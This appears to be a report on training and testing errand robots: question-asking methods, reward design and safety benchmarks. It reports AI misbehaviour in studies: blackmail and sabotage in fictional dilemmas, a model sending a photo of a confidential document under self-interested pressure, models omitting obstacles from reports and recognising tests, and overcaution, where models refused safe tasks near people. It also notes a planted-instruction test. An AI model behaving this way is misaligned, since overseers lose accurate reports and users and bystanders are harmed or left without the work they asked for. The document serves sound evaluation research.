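Ask-to-Act needs a model to decide in advance which questions are useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, a method for software agents published in October, measure usefulness by trying the same situation with and without the question. They pause a simulated task, keep the user's hidden wishes the same, and run it several times from that point. In some runs the agent asks a particular question first, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is:

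> average score after asking − average score after carrying on

Suppose a robot scores 6 and 8 on two runs of the dinner errand without asking anything more, for an average of 7. If it first asks whether tonight is special, it scores 9 and 10, so the question adds 2.5 points to the average. If it instead asks about the user's favourite fish and still averages 7, that question adds nothing.

CLEAT uses these comparisons to train two models together. The agent learns to choose questions and use the answers, while a small second model learns to predict each question's value. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The second model has to keep learning throughout training because a question's value depends on how well the agent can use the answer. In one example, a simulated traveller asked for "the same airline logo on every plane".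 The untrained agent copied the phrase into a search that didn't work, while the trained agent interpreted it correctly and found a suitable trip.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on Qwen3-4B, a small model. On IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions, the trained model asked a question for 85.6% of the vague ones. It judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 77.5% for the best alternative. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the outcome of each task reached only 66.1%, which fits the Ask-to-Act finding that rewarding success doesn't reliably teach an agent when to ask.

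The 83.95% is an average over vague and clear instructions. Since the agent was right on 85.6% of the vague ones, it must have been right on less than 83.95% of the clear ones, which means it asked needlessly on more than 16% of them. Even by asking questions, it recovered only about 68% of the details missing from the vague instructions, weighted by importance.

The method works only where developers can return to the same moment and try again. They can do that in a simulation, but not with a real fishmonger who has just sold the last pie. The method also accounts only for what the score includes. If the score omits the burden of interruptions, a question that improves dinner by a hundredth of a point still has a positive value, so the agent asks it.

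### Learning to move without forgetting to ask

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) taught a real robot arm both to ask clarifying questions and to move. The arm had to carry out requests such as "Put the fruit on the plate" when several fruits were on the table. By contrast, CLEAT has no body to control, and the Ask-to-Act robot used ready-made movements.

The system combines a dialogue model with a model that controls the arm. Lin and colleagues first trained the dialogue model on 1,150 conversations written by a language model and checked by people. They then froze it, so further training couldn't change it, and trained the rest of the system on 410 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm remotely. When the dialogue model classifies a request as unclear, the arm stays still while the robot asks a question. If the requested object isn't there, the robot refuses.

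The Ask-to-Clarify robot completed 82.7% of its trials across 11 tasks, with 20 trials per task. π0, a leading robot-control model, completed 79.1%, even though it received clear instructions and never had to ask questions. Ask-to-Clarify succeeded in half its trials on the hardest task, dropping a cube through a slot.

When the dialogue model was not frozen during training, learning to move completely erased the system's ability to resolve unclear requests, and the system failed every task in that comparison. This is the most useful result for errand robots, because a manufacturer could cause the same problem with an update that improves how its robot carries a ladder, and might not notice if it tested only the carrying.

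### What demonstrations leave out

Users can also teach a robot by showing it what to do, but a demonstration doesn't reveal which parts matter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) looks at how much a person's demonstrations vary. If someone does a thing the same way every time, they probably mean to. If the way they do it varies a lot, they may not care about it, or they may care but have been concentrating on something else.

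Suppose the user guides the robot down a drive with a ladder four times, past a parked car and a flowerbed. These are the distances in centimetres:

| | Walk 1 | Walk 2 | Walk 3 | Walk 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the car | 50 | 52 | 48 | 50 | 2.7 |
| From the flowerbed | 20 | 80 | 45 | 95 | 1,150 |

The variance is the sum of the squared differences from the average, divided by one less than the number of walks. For the flowerbed, the average is 60 and the differences are −40, 20, −15 and 35, so the variance is 3,450 ÷ 3 = 1,150.

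To judge whether a variance of 1,150 is high, the method compares it with many simulated demonstrations by people who care about a distance and people who don't. Suppose a variance of about this size turns up in 2% of simulations where the person cares and is paying attention, and in 40% of the others. If the robot considered both cases equally likely beforehand, it should now be 0.40 ÷ 0.42, or about 95%, sure that the user wasn't controlling the distance from the flowerbed.

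The robot still can't tell whether the user minds about the flowerbed. A standard method would lead it to assume they don't, because such methods treat inconsistent behaviour as a sign that something is unimportant. With this method, the robot says what it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug past a laptop. When the robot named what it was unsure about, their new demonstrations improved what it learned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When people got no explanation, or only watched the robot's current behaviour, their demonstrations made what it learned slightly worse. The explanation helped largely because the robot used it to decide what to learn from the new demonstrations. When the robot learned as if people had attended to everything equally, even demonstrations given after an explanation made what it learned worse. People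 didn't find teaching with explanations less tiring, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

Demonstrating is hard work, so a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had the robot show two simulated movements and ask which was better. The robot's questions focused on whatever the demonstrations had left unclear. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13% on average after five questions, and by up to 30.8%. An errand robot could similarly show the user two routes past the flowerbed.

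People can be consistent by accident, though. If the driveway is so narrow that every walk passes 50 cm from the car, the robot will infer a preference that the user may not have. The original method also uses a language model to discard features that seem irrelevant before examining the variance. If the model discards a flowerbed as irrelevant to carrying a ladder, the robot never asks about it.

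### Training on principles and reasons

Nobody can demonstrate every errand, so developers also want training that carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a competitor's work. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

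Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to the test cases reduced its rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These are much less like the test, since the assistant has no action of its own to take. Yet 3 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

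A developer could train a robot on written conversations about errands. A user might ask, "My neighbour's out. Should I go through the side gate to return their ladder?" A good answer would explain that the neighbour isn't there to object and that the ladder can wait. The same reasoning applies to leaving a parcel in someone's porch or borrowing their hose, so the training wouldn't have to include those cases. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models could supply many of the principles. Such conversations are cheap to produce because they require no robot, but a robot can't learn from them how to read a chalkboard or keep a ladder level.

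There are good reasons to doubt this would be enough. In Anthropic's December statement *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents in which AIs behave well or badly. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and they didn't extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. By contrast, the improvements Kutasov and colleagues measured survived later reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and documents, so it isn't clear why their results differed.

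The first result suggests that a developer who trains a robot on groceries and returns should add reasons to every example. Lindsey's statement suggests that the developer still shouldn't assume a robot that respects garden gates will behave well the first time it collects a prescription or feeds a neighbour's cat. The robot should start each new kind of errand with a low spending limit and ask more questions.

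Training works better when developers can measure the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten failures that already had benchmarks, including deception. The best methods reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used. False reports about an errand are therefore a more promising target for training than bad manners in a queue, which are harder to measure.

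### Choosing a training route

| Route | What it needs | What it rewards or copies | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with scored questions | A simulator and a model that knows the right answers | Success, progress and useful questions | A small penalty leads to far too many questions |
| Paired runs | A situation that developers can restart | Questions that improve the result | It ignores anything the score leaves out |
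| Dialogues plus motor training | Conversations and remote-controlled demonstrations | Good questions and skilled movements | Motor training erases the ability to ask |
| Demonstrations with follow-up questions | A few demonstrations and a patient user | Whatever the user does consistently | It mistakes accidents for intentions |
| Principles and reasons | Written advice, stories and rules | Good explanations | The lessons may not reach the robot's actions |

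A developer could combine these methods, since they teach different things. Training could start with written reasons and dialogues, move to paired runs in a simulated shop, and then use the user's demonstrations once the robot is in the home. The dialogue model should stay frozen while the robot learns to move.

### A reward for the dinner errand

Reinforcement learning on the dinner errand needs a formula that scores each run. One possibility, with invented weights, is:

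> reward = 50 × C − 2 × O − 3 × Q − 2 × H − 200 × F

- **C** (completion) is 1 if a suitable dinner is home on time, and 0 otherwise.
- **O** (overspending) is the number of dollars spent beyond what the user would have allowed.
- **Q** is the number of questions.
- **H** is harm to third parties, in dollars.
- **F** is the number of important facts that the robot misreports or leaves out.

A robot that buys the right dinner within budget after two questions, harms nobody and reports honestly scores 50 − 6 = 44.

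**A robot that never asks.** Suppose there is a 20% chance that "something nice" meant only a dessert, and a separate 10% chance that a guest doesn't eat fish. Either would make the fish pie a failure. If the robot asks about both, it can always buy something suitable. The expected rewards are:

| What the robot asks | Each question costs 3 | Each question costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | **36** |
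| Whether to buy the whole meal | 42 | 33 |
| Whether everyone eats fish | 37 | 28 |
| Both | **44** | 26 |

If the penalty is 12 points per question, the robot learns not to ask and gets the dinner wrong 28% of the time. Without any penalty, it would have no reason to avoid asking about minor details such as the carrier bag.

**A robot that never buys.** The fish pie comes to $102.50 with extras. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user would have allowed only $90, and that nothing cheaper feeds six. The expected overspending is 0.1 × $12.50 = $1.25. If overspending has a weight of 2, this reduces the expected reward from 50 to 47.5, so the robot buys the pie. If a developer worried about overspending raises the weight to 50, the expected reward becomes 50 − 62.5 = −12.5. Going home with nothing scores 0, so the robot never buys the pie. The same is true at any weight above 40.

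The penalty for lying has to be large enough to make up for the lies that nobody detects. If the robot overspends by $15, it loses 30 points. Suppose the developer takes the spending figure from the robot's own report, and checks catch one false report in five. With a penalty of 100 points, a robot that hides the overspending loses only 20 points on average, so it scores better by lying. A penalty of 200 raises the average loss to 40, which is enough to deter this lie but not one that hides $25 of overspending. Taking the total from the receipt would be safer.

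The nut allergy still needs its own rule outside this formula. Even if serving nuts took away 1,000 points, a 1% chance of nuts would lower the robot's expected score by only 10, and it would still buy the pie to earn 50.

Because most of this reward arrives at the end of the errand, the robot may learn as little from it as the Ask-to-Act robot learned from success alone. It would probably also need rewards along the way, such as one for finding out what is in the pie. These should be small enough that the robot can't earn more reward by asking questions than by bringing home dinner.

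### Why user ratings miss harm to strangers

Star ratings from users can miss harm to other people, although collecting them would be easier than choosing weights. The user is in a meeting during the errand and sees only the dinner. The neighbour sees the damaged flowerbed but doesn't get to rate anything, and the user may even benefit from the damage.

Suppose users give five stars when dinner is on time and three when it is late. The robot is late 10% of the time if it walks round the flowerbed and 5% of the time if it walks through it. Its average rating is 4.8 stars for going round and 4.9 for trampling the flowers, so training on ratings teaches it to trample them. The formula above gives the shortcut 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 extra points for punctuality but subtracts 40 points for $20 of damage, so the robot goes round.

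A profile built from the user's corrections has the same gap, because users rarely correct a robot for harming someone else when they weren't there to see it. The neighbour may not notice the damage until the next day, and may not know which robot did it. People who lose their place in a queue to a robot will mostly go home without complaining to its user.

A reward model trained on people's ratings can miss harm even when the raters see everything the robot does. Merker and colleagues point out that a robot with a safety filter shows people only acceptable behaviour, and they cite evidence that reward models trained on such examples score unacceptable behaviour too highly. For example, a model trained only on errands that left flowerbeds intact may not give a low score to one in which the robot tramples them.

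Developers therefore need to get this information from sources other than the user. A simulator can record every broken flower and lost place in a queue, and can safely include runs in which the robot behaves badly. Developers could also pay people to watch the same errand from the point of view of the neighbour, the fishmonger or the next customer, and rate how the robot treated that person. They shouldn't simply average those ratings with the user's, because the enjoyment of six dinner guests would then outweigh the damage to one neighbour's garden.

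## How could this behaviour be tested?

A developer who trained a robot in these ways would still need to check how it behaved on new errands. Current robot tests cover part of this, mostly physical safety and simple deliveries.

### What current robot tests cover

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests semantic safety, the many common-sense limits on what a robot should do around people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, built from real scenes and hospital injury reports, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers more of the rarer injuries and adds generated video and tasks about physical constraints. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, reports that every leading model broke the constraints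 at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Those models, including GPT-5, are now old.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. It tests a planning model that directs another model, which moves the robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the planner will refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and ask for human help when it is unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also lists monitoring the surroundings. Neither announcement gives scores for the new benchmark.

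An errand robot needs all these abilities, but *ARC* points out that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. A robot could do well on ASIMOV-Agentic and still carry the ladder through a gate it had no permission to open.

*Butter-Bench*, from the company Andon Labs, is closer to an errand. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot without arms and had it deliver butter in a real building. Each model tried six tasks five times. For comparison, three people steered the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. These are the success rates for the three best models:

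| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
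| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The two worst results are the most relevant to the dinner errand, where the neighbour is out and somebody has to take the food. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, and the robot was back on its charger six seconds later. All these models have since been replaced, so the tasks are now more useful than the scores.

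Sharrock and colleagues also tested how a robot treats other people's information. They made the model believe that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger if it sent a picture of a laptop showing a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested current models with RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. The tasks check whether a robot can:

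- refuse a harmful instruction, such as putting a phone in water
- find a safer plan, such as moving a cup around a laptop
- stop when something changes, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket it is filling
- ignore a planted instruction, such as a note telling it to put a power bank in water
- remember an earlier warning

GPT-6 Astra caused harm, or a clear risk of it, in 11% of simulated runs and 2 of 13 physical ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3 of 13 physical runs. In one of them, it put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round. The errand robot may have to remember a guest's allergy for months.

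None of these tests has a robot spend money, deal with strangers and handle somebody else's property on the same errand. Software tests cover some of the missing parts. The Agent Money Benchmark includes dishonest sellers, and iPrefBench includes details that only the user knows. But a robot could pass each test separately and still fail an errand that combines them, for example by rushing the ladder job because a seller had kept it talking.

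### Five levels of dealing with unclear requests

*ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta, offers a scale for one part of the missing test. D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, divide an agent's ability to deal with unclear or impossible requests into five tiers. An agent reaches a tier only if it also does well on all the lower ones. The examples here come from the dinner errand:

| Tier | What the agent can do | Example |
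|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise a task that its body can't do | It refuses to carry a ladder that is too heavy |
| 2 | Recognise a task that its sensors or available actions don't allow | It explains that it can't taste the pie |
| 3 | Notice that a request lacks information | It sees that "the ladder" could be either of two |
| 4 | Talk to the user until the request is complete | It asks about the occasion, the guests and the time |
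| 5 | Notice a new gap during the task and ask about it | It asks for another choice when the pie sells out |

The tiers are a guide for test designers and have no scores. They help locate a failure, since a robot that never notices the second ladder needs different training from one that notices it and guesses.

As a target, though, the scale scores robots that ask a lot of questions too highly. A robot could reach tier 4 by asking ten questions about dinner, including several it could have answered from old receipts. D'Oro and colleagues cover learning a user's preferences separately, under personalisation. Tier 5 also assumes that the user is free to answer. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sensibly recommends judging requests for help together with the response time and the burden on people.

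### Changing one fact at a time

A test of the dinner errand can borrow the method of *Preference Is Not Permission*, which changed one fact and kept the rest fixed. The base case should be one in which the robot can do everything without asking:

- The usual fish pie costs $90, or $102.50 with its dish and bag, and the household's ceiling is $110.
- A $140 seafood dinner is also on the counter.
- The butcher next door has an $84 chicken pie with a clear label, and the same guests have eaten it before.
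- The neighbour is out but has written, "Just leave the ladder round the side."

The testers then make six changed versions:

| Fact | Base case | Changed version | What the robot should do after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The fish pie costs $90 | It costs $140 | Buy the chicken pie |
| Return policy | No returns | Full refund | Still buy the fish pie |
| Allergy | The fish pie's label lists every ingredient, and none is a nut | It has no label, and the fishmonger doesn't know | Buy the chicken pie |
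| User | In meetings until five | Free all afternoon | Still buy the fish pie without asking |
| Ladder | The neighbour's name is on the wooden one | There is no name on either | Leave both in the garage until the user is free |
| Seller | Takes the order | Insists that good hosts buy the seafood | Still buy the fish pie |

Three of the changes shouldn't affect what the robot does. A refund doesn't give it authority to spend $140, and it doesn't need to ask about a pie the family buys regularly just because the user is available to answer. Without these versions, a robot that asked a question after every change would look careful.

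Developers should report the results for each version separately. A robot that always bought the fish pie and returned the wooden ladder would be right in four of the seven versions, so it would score 57% while ignoring the differences between them.

Changing one fact at a time doesn't test how facts combine. If the fish pie costs $140 and the user is in a meeting, the robot should buy the chicken. If the pie costs the same but the user is free, a quick question is also reasonable, since the family prefers fish. Testing every combination of six facts would take 2⁶ = 64 versions. A fair compromise is to test the base case, the six single changes and all 15 pairs, which takes 22 versions. The testers should also vary the food, the names and the layout, or a developer could train a robot to recognise this particular fishmonger.

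### From text to the street

In a text test, a language model reads a description of the errand and writes what it would do. Testers can run thousands of cases in a day and find errors of judgement, such as treating the refund as permission. A model that gives away the wrong ladder in a text test isn't ready to control a robot. The description shouldn't point out the problem. If it includes the sentence "There is no label on the pie", the model doesn't have to notice that the label is missing.

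In simulation, the robot has to look for the label and the name on the ladder, and it can fail without hurting anyone. In RoboRisk's simulator, runs with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took about four minutes and cost about $0.79 each, so 3,000 runs would cost roughly $2,400. A full errand would cost more, because those tasks involved only a robot arm and a few objects. The main weakness is that simulated people stand where the designers put them and don't get annoyed.

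In the next stage, the robot meets actors at a real counter in a mock shop. One plays the fishmonger and follows a script, so that every robot hears the same sales talk. Other people queue behind the robot without knowing what it is supposed to do. Testers can then see whether the robot stands too close, holds up the line or misreads a chalkboard.

Testing on a real robot can also reveal caution that didn't appear in simulation. In RoboRisk, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks involving people. On the real arm, they never safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed someone a small knife, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Many of the runs never got as far as the required movement. Zhu and colleagues call this the Human-Presence Gap. There were only a few such trials, and it is reasonable to hesitate with a cleaver, but a robot that hesitated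 in the same way with a pie would block the counter.

In supervised public errands, a person follows the robot with a stop button while it shops for a real household. Only this stage involves strangers who never agreed to a test, so it can show what the designers forgot. The testers need the shop's consent, and they shouldn't plant hazards, such as an unlabelled pie that somebody might eat. They should count every press of the stop button as a failure unless the video shows that the robot was already stopping.

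This stage is also the slowest and the hardest to control. The supervisor's presence may make passers-by more relaxed than they would be around a robot on its own.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it counts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Errands finished correctly and on time, without a remote operator | The food, the ladder and the clock |
| Overreach | Errands in which the robot did something the user wouldn't have allowed unasked | Receipts, video and the user's earlier answers |
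| Overcaution | Errands in which the robot stopped or asked when it should have gone ahead | The same |
| Needless questions | Questions whose answers the robot already had, could have looked up or wouldn't have acted on | Message log |
| Harm to third parties | Injuries, damage, lost time and intrusions, listed by severity | Video and interviews |
| False reports | Reports with a false statement or an important omission | Receipts and video |

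The testers need all six because a robot can do well on one by failing another. For example, a robot could avoid overreaching by never leaving the house, but then it wouldn't do the errand. RoboRisk reports a real case of this with the Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, which caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely completed only 28% of them. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it wouldn't put down a plate that had nothing to do with peanuts.

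The results should also separate unfinished errands from wrong ones. On the dinner errand, coming home with nuts is dangerous, while coming home without food is only inconvenient. In *Butter-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, tried to move closer to check, got lost and gave up. The benchmark scored that as a failure, the same as choosing the wrong bag.

Testers can check a robot's report by splitting it into separate claims. If the robot says, "Dinner cost $102.50, and the ladder is back next door," they can check the price against the receipt and the ladder's return against the video. They should then list any important facts the robot left out. If the ladder scratched the gate on the way in and the robot didn't mention it, the report is misleading even though both claims are true.

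Omissions deserve attention because newer models may be more prone to them. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

### Asking the people it met

The testers should ask the fishmonger, the next people in the queue and the neighbour how the robot affected them. Video of a customer stepping back from the counter doesn't show whether the customer was frightened or making room, and the user, who was in a meeting, can't say either. The testers should also ask whether these people would object if the robot came every week, because someone may tolerate it once for its novelty but resent it by the tenth visit.

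The testers also need to find customers who gave up on the queue because of the robot, since interviewing only those who stayed will make it look more popular than it is. They can follow up with everyone who came into the mock shop, but in public they may only be able to count the people who turn away.

Each person should rate only how the robot treated them, because third parties can't judge everything it does. The fishmonger, for example, doesn't know the user's spending limit and would probably have given the $140 sale the highest rating. The results should include the worst ratings as well as the average, because one shopper's broken foot is serious even if the other 99 were satisfied.

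### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a robot has no serious failures in n runs. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, this gives approximately

> p = 3 ÷ n

If testers see no serious failures in 300 runs, they can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. They need 3,000 runs without a serious failure to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. If one serious failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of runs, so the testers need roughly 475 runs to support the 1% claim.

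Physical tests rarely reach these numbers. Zhu and colleagues added a safeguard in which a separate model reviews the task, each action and certain irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper. With it, four of the five models caused no harm in 13 physical runs, but 13 runs without harm are compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%. Small samples can also make a robot look worse than it is. A model that failed a *Butter-Bench* task five times out of five could have a true success rate of up to 45%.

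The runs also have to be independent. With the same safeguard, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, which consisted of 92 tasks run three times each. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on its rate of harm would be 1.1%. If the three runs of each task always came out the same way, there would be only 92 independent results, and the bound would be 3.3%. Buying the same pie from the same actor 300 times would provide even less independent evidence.

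Splitting the runs between versions weakens the claim about each one. If 300 runs without a failure are divided equally among the seven versions, each gets about 43, so the upper bound on the failure rate for any one version, such as errands with an unlabelled pie, is about 7%. Developers should put most of their runs into the versions where failure would be most serious.

If each run in the mock shop takes an hour, including resetting the shop, 3,000 runs would keep one robot busy for 75 forty-hour weeks. A developer could realistically do 3,000 runs in simulation and 300 in the shop. The simulated runs can't replace the missing physical runs, because they don't measure the same failures. If an update changes the robot's model, the developer has to start the runs again.

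Even a serious failure rate of 0.1% may be too high. If 10,000 households each sent a robot on one errand a week, that rate would mean 520 serious failures a year.

### How a test can mislead

**Simulated users can be too helpful.** They always answer at once, so a robot that asks them about everything does well. Testers can make them reply an hour late, answer "whatever you think" or name the wrong room when the robot asks where the ladder is. Testers should base the frequency of each behaviour on records of how real people reply, and have real people play the user in some runs.

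**Model judges miss failures.** A language model that scores thousands of runs may accept a confident report without checking it. If the judge catches only 80% of serious failures, 300 runs that it passes support an upper bound on the serious failure rate of 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8) = 1.25%, rather than the 1% they would support if it caught them all. Ordinary software can compare totals with receipts more reliably. For the video, two people should independently score a sample of runs, including some that the judge passed. People judged the outcomes of more than 3,000 runs for RoboRisk, so much of this work can feasibly be done by hand.

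**People disagree about the right answer.** The fifteen people in *Preference Is Not Permission* often disagreed about when an agent could buy something unasked. Testers should have a panel judge each version before any robot attempts it, and score the robot as right or wrong only where nearly everyone on the panel agrees, as they should about the nuts. For the other versions, testers can compare what the robot did with what its own user would allow. The user should write this down before seeing what the robot did, because enjoying a $140 dinner might change their mind.

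**The robot may recognise the test.** Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz considers it safe to assume that, unless something changes, later versions will always recognise this. That assumption goes further than the finding, which comes from software tests. But a mock setting gives a robot plenty of clues, such as a fishmonger who repeats the same sentence or a garage containing only two ladders.

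A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would on a real errand. Its written reasoning might reveal that it has recognised the test, but OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay visible as training continues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The sample-size calculation doesn't account for test recognition. If the robot recognised the test in 40% of 300 runs without a failure, only the other 180 would be evidence about its normal behaviour, and the testers wouldn't know which ones those were. The bound on its failure rate would then rise to 1.7%.

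Testers can check whether the robot behaves better when it recognises a test by running the same case with and without obvious clues, such as a sign saying "test area". If the robot overspends less often when the sign is up, its clean record in the mock shop is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. If there is no difference, it may still have recognised both cases as tests. A real errand is harder to mistake for a test, so the public stage should use households that actually want the dinner. After the robot goes on sale, the developer can compare a random sample of its reports with the receipts, with the users' consent, and see whether the robot makes more mistakes than it did in the tests.
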